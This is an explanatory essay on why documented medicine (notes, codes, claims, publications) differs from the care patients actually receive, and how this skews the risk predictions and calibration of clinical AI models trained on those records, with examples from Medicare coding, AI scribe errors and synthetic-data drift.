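# Why documented medicine differs from clinical medicine, and what this does to clinical AI

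## What a health record is, and what clinical AI learns from it

Clinical AI is software that uses patterns in earlier medical data to estimate something about a patient, such as the chance of a stroke, or to answer medical questions. Most of those data come from patient records kept by hospitals and clinics and from published medical writing. Clinicians keep records to look after patients and to get paid, journals print what their editors accept, and much of what happens to patients appears in neither. A model trained on such data therefore learns documented medicine, which differs from actual care in partly predictable ways.

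In an ordinary visit, a woman of 62 in the United States sees her family doctor because she is tired and her thighs ache. A nurse takes her blood pressure and weight. The doctor asks questions, examines her, suspects an underactive thyroid and orders a thyroid test and a blood count. By evening her file holds the two measurements, the orders, a note of a few lines, a diagnosis code for fatigue and a charge. The test results arrive the next day. The file does not show that the aches began after she started a cholesterol pill, or that she now takes it every other day. She did not think to mention this, and her medication list still shows one pill daily. The doctor briefly considered heart disease, and a blood test for muscle damage, but pursued neither and wrote nothing down about them. The file also has no data from the two months she had symptoms before the visit.

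The code is also correct. The CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting*, the US rules for applying the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), bar outpatient coders from coding a diagnosis that the doctor calls "probable" or "suspected". They code the symptom instead. (Hospitals follow a different practice for the patients they admit.) So the suspicion of thyroid disease appears in the note, if the doctor wrote it there, but not in the codes.

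*Clinical medicine* is what happens to patients and what clinicians notice, decide and decide against, whether or not anyone writes it down. It includes all of that visit and the two months before it. *Documented medicine* is the part that reaches a record, a code, a bill or a publication. The distinction isn't a criticism, because a doctor who wrote down every thought would have time for very few patients.

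Another label, *success-centric data*, covers data that favour completed, recognised and payable care, or positive study results. In journals, success means a positive result, since a trial in which the drug worked is more likely to be published. In records and bills, success means that somebody recognised the problem, named it and charged for it, whether or not the patient did well. Hospital databases include many people who did badly, and *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2018) points out that healthy people are underrepresented in them. An illness that nobody recognised is missing from the data, however sick the patient was.

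### Who writes the record, and why

An electronic health record (EHR) is one care organisation's digital file of a patient's notes, orders, results, medicines and codes. Different people write these parts for different readers.

Doctors and nurses write notes for colleagues, for their own memory, and because payers want documentation for nearly every bill. Denny (2012), in *Mining Electronic Health Records in the Genomics Era*, calls these notes the "best record of what providers thought", though software has trouble reading them. Some clinicians now use an ambient AI scribe, which records the conversation and uses a language model to draft a note that the clinician reviews, edits and signs, as *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes. In August 2025, 14% of the 1,003 British general practitioners surveyed in *Ambient AI in primary care* used one. A scribe may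 well capture more of what the patient says, but it can't record what the doctor thinks and doesn't say.

Clinicians enter orders to obtain X-rays, medicines or consultations, and laboratories, monitors and radiologists send back results. Researchers may receive these records with much of the detail missing. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of emergency and intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. Its order tables typically give the date and time of an order but little else about it, and they don't include orders that a doctor considered but did not place. Its table of bacterial cultures has only the final reading, without the interim results that clinicians received while they were deciding what to do. Medication records also differ in what they can establish. A hospital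 can scan each dose as a nurse gives it, but an outpatient prescription is evidence only that someone prescribed the drug.

Codes exist mainly for billing and statistics. In the Boston data, trained professionals read the signed notes and then assigned up to 39 diagnosis codes per hospital stay. Their coding rules serve insurers, administrators and regulators, and *Graph-based signal integration for high-throughput phenotyping* warns that these rules were not designed to preserve clinical reality. The codes then go to the payer with the charges but without the notes, and become *claims data*. *Evaluation of the completeness of a medical record dataset* identifies claims and EHRs as the two main sources of what researchers call real-world data.

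Researchers can measure how much a given part of the record captures. Denny reports a comparison of procedure codes with the completed colonoscopies documented at one institution. The codes identified 106 of 174 colonoscopies, a *capture rate* (the share of true events of one kind that appear in the data) of 61%. The most common reason for a miss was that another hospital had done the colonoscopy. Only one code did not correspond to a real colonoscopy.

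### Three kinds of clinical AI

Clinical AI systems differ in what they train on, and so in which part of documented medicine they inherit.

*Risk predictors* train on structured records. The developer turns each past patient into a row of features (age, blood pressure, earlier diagnoses) and adds a label, the outcome to predict. The choice of label is not obvious. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that a developer could define cardiovascular disease in many ways, such as by certain phrases in the notes, and that facilities have incentives to under-report some outcomes and over-report others. Ghassemi and colleagues add that a pneumonia code may mean only that a clinician checked the patient for pneumonia.

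*Next-event models* don't need a separate label for each question. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes how the developer rewrites each record as a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The sequence starts with the patient's demographics, followed by every vital sign, laboratory result, medicine and procedure in order of time. The model trains by predicting the next token. To estimate the risk of an event, a user gives the model a patient's history, has it generate many possible continuations and counts how many include the event. If 4 of 25 continuations include a stroke, the estimated risk is 16%.

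The largest published example is Comet, which Waxler, Blazek and colleagues trained on 115 billion events from 118 million patients, pooled from health systems that use Epic's EHR software (*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, 2025). On 78 tasks it generally matched or beat models built for each task, though it fell short on the outcomes of patients treated for high cholesterol, for reasons the developers could not identify. Comet was trained and scored on recorded events, so when it predicts heart failure, it predicts that a code for heart failure will appear. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) notes that the timelines these models generate come from historical patterns, and that their probabilities may not match reality unless someone calibrates and audits them.

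Language models train mostly on published text: websites, textbooks, papers and guidelines. Developers can also train them further on health records. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), a guide for clinicians, explains that these models adjust their internal weights according to how words and conditions occur together in the text, so they form weaker associations for rare diseases and atypical presentations. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, a position paper, argues that models learn about treatment from publications and guidelines, which are human opinion and synthesis, when they could learn from data on what happened to treated patients. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, of which nearly half tested models on questions in the style of medical exams and only 5% used real patient data.

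### Missing data

Statisticians sort missing values by the reason they are missing, because the reason decides whether an analyst can repair the gap.

Values are *missing completely at random* when the reason they are missing has nothing to do with the patient. Ghassemi and colleagues give the example of a power cut that erases some results for lactate, a substance in the blood that rises in severe illness. The remaining results are a fair sample of the full set, so an analyst who drops the incomplete cases loses precision but introduces no bias.

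The term *missing at random* is misleading, because the values it describes are not missing randomly in the everyday sense. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) use blood pressure as an example. Doctors measure it less often in young, healthy people, who tend to have lower blood pressure, so the missing values are lower on average than the recorded ones. But the file also includes age and heart disease. If, among people of the same age and heart health, those with and without a reading have similar blood pressure, the values are missing at random and the analyst can estimate them from the recorded ones.

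That repair fails for values *missing not at random*, where the gap depends on the missing value itself. The same paper gives body mass index as an example. A doctor who sees that a patient is overweight is more likely to weigh him and record the figure. If two patients' records otherwise match, the one without a figure is therefore still probably lighter. No test on the dataset can settle whether this has happened, because it would need the missing values, so the analyst has to argue from knowledge of how the clinic works. Many researchers assume the easier case, in which values are missing completely at random. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* cites a review of 46 studies of methods for filling gaps in EHRs, in which this was the most common simulation, used in 63%.

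The muscle test that the family doctor did not order is plausibly missing not at random, since she skipped it because of a judgement about the patient that appears nowhere in the file. The missing test at least leaves a visible empty field, whereas a dataset normally counts any patient without a diagnosis code as free of the disease. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* notes that a positive label may be reliable, while the lack of one may mean either that the patient has no disease or that somebody missed it.

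### Measures of accuracy

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) contains a worked example with all the measures needed below. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Researchers tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour and 460 a benign one, and flagged every woman with an estimate of 10% or more. They flagged 578 women, 414 of whom had cancer.

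*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 296 of 460, or 64%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 414 of 578, or 72%. A doctor looking at a flag wants the PPV, because she doesn't yet know whether the patient has the condition, and sensitivity applies only to patients who do.

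Two further measures concern the probabilities themselves. The *AUROC* is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and ADNEX scored 0.91. *Calibration* is the agreement between estimated and observed risk: among patients given a risk of 10%, about one in ten should have the condition. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as there were 23% more cancers than the total its estimates implied. A model with a good AUROC can still be poorly calibrated, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though no woman would then appear to need major surgery.

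### What a model learns from recorded labels

The record can be assessed as if it were a test for disease. Its sensitivity is the capture rate, s. Its specificity, c, is the share of people without the disease who have no code for it.

Suppose 1,000 patients look identical to a model and have a true risk of 10%, so 100 of them have the disease. With a capture rate of 30%, clinicians recognise and code 30 of those 100. If nobody else gets the code by mistake, the training data contain 30 positive labels and 970 negative ones, and 70 of the negative labels are wrong.

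Most such models train by minimising *log loss*, a penalty that grows steeply as the model assigns more probability to the wrong answer. If a share q of the labels is positive and the model predicts p for everyone in the group, the average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. Van Calster and colleagues class log loss as strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities give the best expected score. These probabilities are correct with respect to the labels, so the model learns to predict 3% here because q is 3%.

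In general, for a patient with features x and true risk r(x),

P(recorded | x) = r(x)s(x) + (1 − r(x))(1 − c(x)).

The first term counts true cases that are recorded, and the second counts false codes. In the example, their sum is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.03. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derived the equation for faulty labels of any kind, with error rates that may differ from case to case. The equation also applies to next-event models, because they train with the same kind of loss on the next token. It fits language models only loosely, because they train on text such as journal sentences, which don't label individual patients.

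Adding another hundred million patients, documented in the same way, would only bring the estimate closer to 3%. The usual test would not expose the error, because developers normally test a model on held-out records from the same source. In those records 3% of similar patients have the code, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Waxler and colleagues found that diagnoses were about as common in Comet's simulated years as in the same patients' actual records for the year, which is good evidence that the model had learned the records. The AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, would not expose the error either. If the capture rate is the same for everyone and there are no false codes, every risk shrinks by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. If capture is unequal, as it is between some groups of patients, the ranking can change as well. The error causes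 harm when someone acts on the number. A doctor who orders a scan at a risk of 5% would not scan these patients if she relied on the model, even though their true risk meets her threshold.

False codes push the estimate up. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (Stummer, 2026) describes a German doctor who gives a patient with borderline blood pressure the full hypertension code, because it is the nearest one available and justifies the visit for the payer. Stummer's argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens, but for rare diseases even a low rate would matter. If a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, the capture rate stays at 30% and 1% of healthy people carry the code by mistake, the records of 100,000 people will contain 30 true cases and 999 false ones. A model trained on them learns a risk of 1.03%, ten times too high, and 97% of its positive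 labels are wrong.

Menon and colleagues also rearrange the equation to give the true risk, r = (P(recorded) − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1). This requires s + c to exceed 1, since at exactly 1 the recorded risk is the same whatever the true risk. Knowing s and c is harder, because it requires finding out who was really ill from a source other than the record. Shen, Isenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample*, did this for Alzheimer's disease by comparing brain autopsies with diagnoses made in life among members of a health system in Washington State. Only some members had consented to an autopsy, and they were not a random sample, so the researchers first had to model who ended up in the autopsy group. Their correction also assumes that s and c are the same for every patient.

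## How an event at the bedside becomes a note, a code and a bill

The 30% capture rate in the example above is invented, and a single figure doesn't show how such a rate arises. Information about an event passes through several people before it reaches a dataset, and any of them can leave the event out or add something that never happened.

### One event in five steps

Two days after a bowel operation, a man of 74 wakes at three in the morning, doesn't know where he is, and pulls at his drip. By breakfast he is lucid again. Doctors call this sudden, fluctuating confusion delirium.

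When a patient becomes confused, someone has to notice. If the nurse is with another patient, he may settle before she gets back. She could also mistake a man without his hearing aids for a confused one. Checking on patients more often would take staff time that the hospital can't charge for.

Suppose she does see him and mentions his confusion on the morning ward round. A junior doctor, who is running late, writes the note while the surgeon talks. The confusion is over, so he covers only the wound, the drain and the diet. His template also inserts "alert and oriented", which nobody has checked. This saves him a few minutes and gives the hospital a note that looks complete.

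After the man goes home, a coder reads the file and *assigns the codes*. If a doctor wrote "delirium", the coder can enter the code for it. If the only trace is a nurse's remark that he was muddled overnight, the coder can't, because coders need a doctor's diagnosis. Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, pays hospitals a set amount per stay, and certain extra diagnoses raise that amount. Some hospitals therefore employ people to ask doctors whether a vague phrase stood for a billable diagnosis. The answer may add a real event that was missing from the record, or make a trivial one look serious. Finally, the hospital *sends the bill*. The bill has limited room for diagnoses, and those that don't affect payment are the easiest to leave off.

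Now take 100 such episodes and some invented pass rates. Staff notice 80% of them, doctors write down 70% of those, coders code 60% of what the doctors wrote, and 90% of the codes reach the payer:

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.30.

The number of delirium episodes falls from 100 to 80, 56, 34 and then 30. Each step loses at most 40% of the episodes that reach it, but together the steps lose 70. Perfect coding would raise the total only to 50, because the coder never sees the 44 episodes that nobody noticed or wrote down. The rates may also differ between episodes. An episode dramatic enough to have a 95% chance of passing each of the four steps has an 81% chance of reaching the bill. If more severe episodes are more likely to pass each step, a model trained on the bills learns about delirium mainly from the most severe cases.

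### Notes compared with the visits they describe

Researchers can measure errors in the writing step by recording a visit and comparing the recording with the note. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 ward-round encounters with 78 surgical patients at two Australian hospitals. A senior clinician identified 1,230 major points in the discussions, meaning those whose omission would probably harm the patient or delay discharge. The notes recorded 67.6% of these correctly, left out 28.3% and contradicted 4.1%. One patient said she still felt nauseous, but her note reads "Denies nausea or vomiting". In another case the surgeon wanted a urinary catheter out, but the intern wrote that it should stay in.

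Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% between interns, and those with more experience did no better. How likely an event is to be recorded therefore depends partly on who is on duty. Everyone knew about the camera, so ordinary notes may well be less accurate. The researchers classed reasoning spoken aloud as a minor point, and the notes omitted 40.6% of minor points, so the reasons for not treating someone can go unrecorded.

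Whether a subject reaches the note also depends on who brings it up. Michael Weiner (2024) and his co-workers recorded 49 primary care visits with 11 clinicians at clinics for US veterans. The notes included fewer than half of the issues that patients raised. When the clinician was the first to mention a psychosocial problem, 92% of notes covered it, compared with 45% when the patient was first. The sample is small and comes from one medical centre and its clinics, but the gap is wide and affects information that the doctor wasn't already looking for.

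Notes also record things that didn't happen. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 visits at two teaching hospitals. The doctors thought the study was about how they used their time. Part of an emergency note is the review of systems, which covers questions about symptoms in up to 14 parts of the body. The doctors typically documented all 14 but had discussed only five. Audio recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems they documented. Much of the excess came from a stock phrase stating that all other systems were negative, and without it the figure rises to 54.2%. For the physical examination, observers confirmed 53.2% of the documented body systems, counting only those where the note described something they could have seen. Three other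 doctors withdrew their data when they learned the study's real purpose, so these results may overstate how accurate such notes are.

Most of the unconfirmed findings concerned parts of the body unrelated to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers did not confirm a documented abdominal or genitourinary examination in 3 of 55 cases, but did not confirm a documented ear, nose or throat examination in 27 of 33. A normal throat recorded for a patient with stomach pain is therefore poor evidence that the throat was healthy, but a model can't distinguish it from a normal finding recorded after someone inspected the throat.

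For *How accurate is the medical record?*, Saul Weiner, Wang and colleagues sent actors with hidden recorders to 36 doctors, who took them for ordinary patients. The doctors' 105 notes contained 636 errors: 455 findings were left out and 181 were recorded that never took place. Nine in ten notes had at least one error. The researchers also compared the charges that the notes and the recordings would justify. The note justified a higher charge than the recording in 21 visits and a lower one in 4. The notes supported billing 40 visits at level 4, the second-highest of the five levels for an office visit, while the recordings supported 23. Carelessness alone should produce mistakes in both directions at about the same rate, so the imbalance suggests that payment has some influence on what doctors write. That influence needn't be deliberate, since a template designed with the billing rules in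 mind would have the same effect on a doctor who never thinks about them.

Medicare began tying payment to the content of notes in 1995, but reduced its documentation requirements for outpatient visits in 2019 and again in 2021, so a study of visits today might find less padding. But models can still be trained on the older notes, and the Boston hospital database described earlier ends in 2019.

### Copied and templated text

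Much of the text in a modern note comes from templates or is copied from elsewhere. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.7 million notes from an academic medical centre in Oregon. In 2018, clinicians typed 29.4% of the text in an average note, templates supplied 55.9%, and 14.7% was copied. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Notes for level 4 visits were about 28% longer than those for level 3 after adjustment for other factors, though this kind of study can't show whether doctors wrote more to satisfy the payer or because their patients were sicker.

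*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) is the largest count of duplicated text in patient notes. It covered all 104 million notes that one Pennsylvania health system produced for adult patients over six years, and counted any run of ten words as duplicated if it had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicates. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 notes to 54.2% in 2020 notes, and nearly half of the duplicated text came from a different author. The method misses paraphrase, so the true figure is probably higher. Steinkamp and his co-authors don't blame the clinicians, because the software requires a new document for every visit and every day in hospital, and copying is the main way to keep old but important facts in view. But copying also spreads mistakes,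 until there are too many copies for anyone to correct.

A model therefore can't reliably infer the strength of the evidence from the number of mentions. If a doctor enters a wrong diagnosis on Monday and colleagues copy it into each day's note until Friday, the file has five notes that agree but rest on one observation. Checking the codes against the notes doesn't help much, since the coder may have read the same copied sentence.

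### How payment changes the codes

Payment has its clearest effect on codes in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run. The program covered about 35 million people in 2025, 55% of those eligible. Medicare pays the insurer for each member based on a risk score calculated partly from the member's diagnosis codes, so more codes bring more money. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for each service, so a doctor treating a knee has little reason to code the patient's old depression as well.

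The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, uses the term *coding intensity* for the difference between risk scores in private plans and the scores the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. According to its report *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), private-plan scores were about 14% higher in 2024, and MedPAC projects that they will be about 10% higher in 2026. Medicare cuts every private-plan score by 5.9%, the minimum the law requires, which would leave the 2026 scores about 4% higher (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04). MedPAC expects this excess to cost $22 billion in 2026.

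The gap shrank mainly because Medicare phased in a new formula for turning codes into scores, which reduced it by an estimated 2.9 percentage points a year from 2024 to 2026. Recorded illness therefore fell relative to traditional Medicare, although patients had not become healthier. The excess also varied widely among insurers. Eight had an average excess of over 20% in 2024, while 16% of members were in plans whose excess was smaller than Medicare's standard cut.

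The size of the effect is disputed. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) that puts coding intensity at only 1.5% to 2%. The Alliance advocates for Medicare Advantage and has an interest in a low number, but CMS runs Medicare and pays the insurers, so the source of the analysis is no reason to dismiss it. A small average would still leave room for large differences between insurers, and a model trained on one insurer's claims will reflect that insurer's coding habits.

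A higher score also doesn't show that the extra codes are false. MedPAC lists fraud and more thorough documentation by the plans among the causes, and notes that doctors in traditional Medicare may not report every diagnosis. It says the available data often can't separate these causes. In the equation above, thorough coding raises the capture rate s, and fraudulent or careless coding lowers the specificity c. Either change produces more positive labels.

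Suppose a disease affects 10% of people in both systems. In traditional Medicare, doctors code 60% of cases and nobody gets the code by mistake, so 6% of people carry it. In the private plan, doctors code 75% of cases and also give the code to 1% of people without the disease, so 8.4% of people carry it (7.5% correctly and 0.9% by mistake). A model trained on these codes, with insurance type as a feature, would rate members of the private plan as 40% more likely to have the disease.

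People keep records less carefully when nothing depends on them. The insurers that send Medicare so many diagnoses must also report their members' visits and treatments, and MedPAC finds those reports incomplete. A plausible reason is that Medicare pays the insurer the same whether a member sees a doctor twice or ten times. A dataset built from these plans could therefore have too many diagnoses and too few visits for the same people. Avoiding trouble can matter as much as earning money. The German doctor in Stummer's example, who coded borderline blood pressure as hypertension, also knew that a symptom code would bring a query from the regional body that handles doctors' payments.

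### Harm that hospitals did not count

Hospitals also keep systems for identifying harm to patients, and the Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) has measured how much of that harm the systems capture. To get a count that didn't depend on them, its reviewers examined the medical records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and identified 299 harm events, the basis of *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022). HHS OIG then asked the hospitals what their systems had recorded about each event and published the answers in July 2025 in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

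Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the numbers. Replies from 154 hospitals covered 266 of the events. Of these, 49% were in none of the hospital's incident-reporting or surveillance systems, and for another 16% the office couldn't tell. The hospitals had captured 94, or 35%. An outside reviewer with the chart could find all 266. An analyst who searched the hospitals' own lists of harm would have missed at least half of them. (The study didn't measure diagnosis codes, so 35% isn't a capture rate for claims data.)

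TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* gives the fullest account of how staff explained the missed events. They did not consider 46% of them to be harm, but known complications or side effects that were part of the normal course of care. Some drug reactions go unreported for this reason. Another 20% were hard to tell apart from the patient's underlying disease. For 16% (18% in Fierce Healthcare's account), the hospital did not normally record such events, for 8% staff agreed that the system should have caught them, and 4% came to light only after discharge. Most of these reasons concern what counts as harm. Hospitals define harm differently, so the same event can be reportable in one hospital and go unrecorded in another, and a model trained on data from both would treat the difference in reporting as a difference in safety.

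Hospitals were no more likely to capture serious events than temporary ones. This counts against the assumption above that the worst cases are the most likely to be captured, at least for this kind of record.

Even when hospitals capture an event, they seldom report it to an outside body. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events externally. Hospitals reported five of those and voluntarily reported another seven. In total, they are known to have reported only 12 of the 266 events, less than 5%, to anyone outside the hospital.

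Hospitals' incident reporting systems have come to capture a larger share of patient harm events. In 2012 HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* put the share at 14%. Between October 2008 and October 2018 it more than doubled, while the share of Medicare patients harmed in hospital hardly changed, going from 27% to about a quarter. A model trained on the reports alone would learn that hospitals had become about twice as dangerous.

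### Software that writes the record

An AI scribe writes the note from the whole conversation and doesn't get tired, so it might be expected to fix the omissions. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. The consultations were UK recordings with actors, US encounters from a research collection, and scenarios written by the researchers, and none involved real patients. AI models searched the notes for possible errors. Two more AI reviewers then tried to refute each one that looked important, and a third settled their disagreements. Of the 5,898 possible errors, 618 remained after this review.

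They appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%. Some were invented names, sexes or dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's file might not have needed to guess. Without those, the share of notes falls to 24.8%.

Omissions made up 23% of the errors, fewer than additions (29%) or incorrect statements (33%). Two of the three products wrote examination findings into notes of telephone calls. Some notes listed tests as done when the doctor still had to arrange them. One clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately changed his mind and chose a wrist brace, but two products recorded the splint as applied. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and a scribe entered an aspirin allergy, which could keep a patient with a heart attack from getting aspirin. These errors turn plans, rejected options and things nobody said into documented facts about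 the patient, and a developer who later trains a model on the note has no recording to check it against.

The number of notes that count as faulty depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues switched a model from a strict instruction to a lenient one, it accepted 79.0% of a sample of candidate errors, up from 9.3%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had an error, depending on the standard. Two clinicians checked some of the results blind and upheld 32 of 33 accepted errors, which supports the strict count. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. Either the strict count is too low, or clinicians tend to agree with any candidate they are shown.

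The fair comparison for AI notes is doctors' own notes, which are far from error-free. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's own study, in which 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits contained invented material. Earlier audits of scribes found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, so these products may not have solved the problem of missing information either.

The evidence on scribes and billing is indirect. In the emergency departments that Berdahl and colleagues studied, human scribes helped with about half of the visits and made little difference to how much of the note observers could confirm. Observers confirmed 53.6% of the documented examination with a scribe and 52.8% without one. For the review of systems, they confirmed 36.7% with a scribe and 40.1% without. Fox and colleagues counted errors but did not look at bills. Still, a scribe that invents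 an examination makes the same kind of error that raised charges in Saul Weiner's study, though under the newer rules an extra examination may add less to the bill. A scribe that records a real diagnosis the doctor would have forgotten to write down also raises the bill. An increase in codes after a hospital buys a scribe doesn't by itself show which of these has happened.

Whatever a scribe writes stays in the file, where future models may train on it. He, Xiang and colleagues tested an extreme version of this in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026). They trained a language model on real clinical text and had it write synthetic records. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on those records, had it write the next set, and repeated the process for four generations.

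The real notes in one collection contained 656 different medical terms. The first synthetic set had 464 and the fourth had 222. In chest X-ray reports, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the researchers' sample by the fourth generation, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. The share of reassuring reports on patients with dangerous disease tripled to 40%. But rare findings did not always disappear. When a model wrote reports from actual X-rays, its detections of collapsed lung rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. The images had not changed, so the researchers attributed the rise to patterns the model had learned from the text. The models seem to drift towards a few stock reports, which can contain alarming findings as easily as normal ones.

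No hospital trains this way. Real files mix human and machine text, clinicians correct at least some of the drafts, and one of the two language models in the text experiments was GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of the change than for its speed. Generating more synthetic text didn't prevent the decline in variety, but mixing in real records and filtering for quality largely did. To do this with hospital files, a developer would have to know which sentences a person wrote, which is hard to establish once colleagues have copied a scribe's draft from note to note.

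## Tests follow suspicion: how models learn what clinicians already think

In the delirium example, the record lost every episode that nobody noticed. When clinicians do notice a problem, their actions enter the record, often long before anyone writes down a diagnosis. A worried nurse retakes a patient's blood pressure after an hour, and a worried doctor orders a test. The software records the time of each act, and a model can use the act and its timing even when the result is normal. This is called *informative presence*, meaning that the existence or timing of a measurement carries information about the patient apart from the result.

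Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will become seriously ill within a day. On the morning round, doctors order a lactate test for 30 of those 50 and for 95 of the other 950. Of the 125 patients with an order, 30 (24%) will become ill, compared with 20 (2.3%) of the 875 without one. A model given only the list of orders can therefore sort patients by risk before the laboratory has analysed any samples, because the orders reflect which patients the doctors were worried about.

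A manager deciding how many intensive-care beds to keep free could use this model, but the doctors who placed the orders would learn little from it. It would be misleading before the round. At six in the morning no patient has an order yet, because no doctor has come, so the model gives every patient a risk of 2.3%, when the true average is 5%. The estimate is too low because a missing order in the training data meant that a doctor had seen the patient and wasn't especially worried.

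### Test timing and survival

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much of this information laboratory tests carry. They checked which of the 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year were still alive three years after that year ended. For 233 of 272 common tests, merely having had the test was associated with survival, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Tested patients usually had a higher risk of death, but the risk was lower for 22 tests, including cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

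The white blood cell count often rises in infection, but the timing of the test can matter more than the result. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived. Patients tested at 4 p.m. did better even when their count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). The gap between tests made an even bigger difference. Survival was 78.9% among patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous one, and 97.4% among those with an abnormally low count at least a year after. A doctor who repeats a blood count within a day generally thinks the patient is ill.

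Agniel and colleagues explain the 4 a.m. result similarly, by noting that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. But hospitals also do much of their routine blood drawing in the early morning, as Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, so some of these tests may indicate little more than an overnight stay. Separating inpatients from everyone else explained part of the pattern but not all of it. The levels of some substances in the blood also follow the body's daily rhythm, regardless of what clinicians suspect.

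The researchers then compared how well a test's timing and its result predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the weekday and the interval since the previous test. It did better than the result for 118 of the 174 tests where either one helped. A model that used both did best for most tests, and for lactate and for troponin, a marker of heart damage, the result predicted survival better than the timing.

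Each of these deliberately crude models used only one type of test and no diagnoses or medicines, so the hour of a blood test would probably add less to a full risk predictor. Agniel and colleagues also warn that such a model might work only at the two hospitals they studied, because other hospitals have different routines. Clinicians also can't always act on a strong predictor; for example, none would delay a test to improve a patient's chances of survival.

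### Studies that keep only well-documented patients

If worried doctors order more tests, sicker patients have fuller records, and a researcher who keeps only patients with enough data will tend to select sicker ones. To measure this effect, *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) used a rating of illness that didn't depend on how full the record was. Anaesthetists assign this rating before a procedure, from class 1 (a normal healthy patient) to class 4 (severe disease that constantly threatens life). They base it partly on seeing the patient and talking to relatives, and can order more tests if something is unclear.

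The sample was 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic at Columbia University's medical centre or one of two affiliated hospitals. In the year before the anaesthetic, class 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders, after adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, type of procedure and other factors. A quarter of the sample had no laboratory results, and more than half had no medication orders. But a full record doesn't always mean serious illness. Patients in the pregnancy and childbirth category averaged 6.3 days with laboratory results, more than the 5.2 days of patients with heart and circulatory disease.

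Suppose a researcher wants to predict death within a year for 1,000 patients. Of these, 200 are seriously ill, with a risk of 20%, and 800 are fairly healthy, with a risk of 2.5%, so 60 patients, or 6%, will die. The researcher keeps only patients with at least two sets of blood results, which leaves 180 of the ill and 240 of the healthy. Of these 420 patients, 42 will die, or 10%. Unless a model trained on them has features that distinguish the two kinds of patient, it will overestimate the average risk for the original 1,000 by two thirds.

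Commonly used filters can remove most of the patients in a dataset. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of them, one at a time, on four datasets with a total of close to 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a large hospital in Los Angeles, 33% of patients remained when the filter required at least one recorded medicine, and 18% when it required six years of observation. In three of the four datasets, the filters affected Black patients the most. The study didn't measure how ill the remaining patients were.

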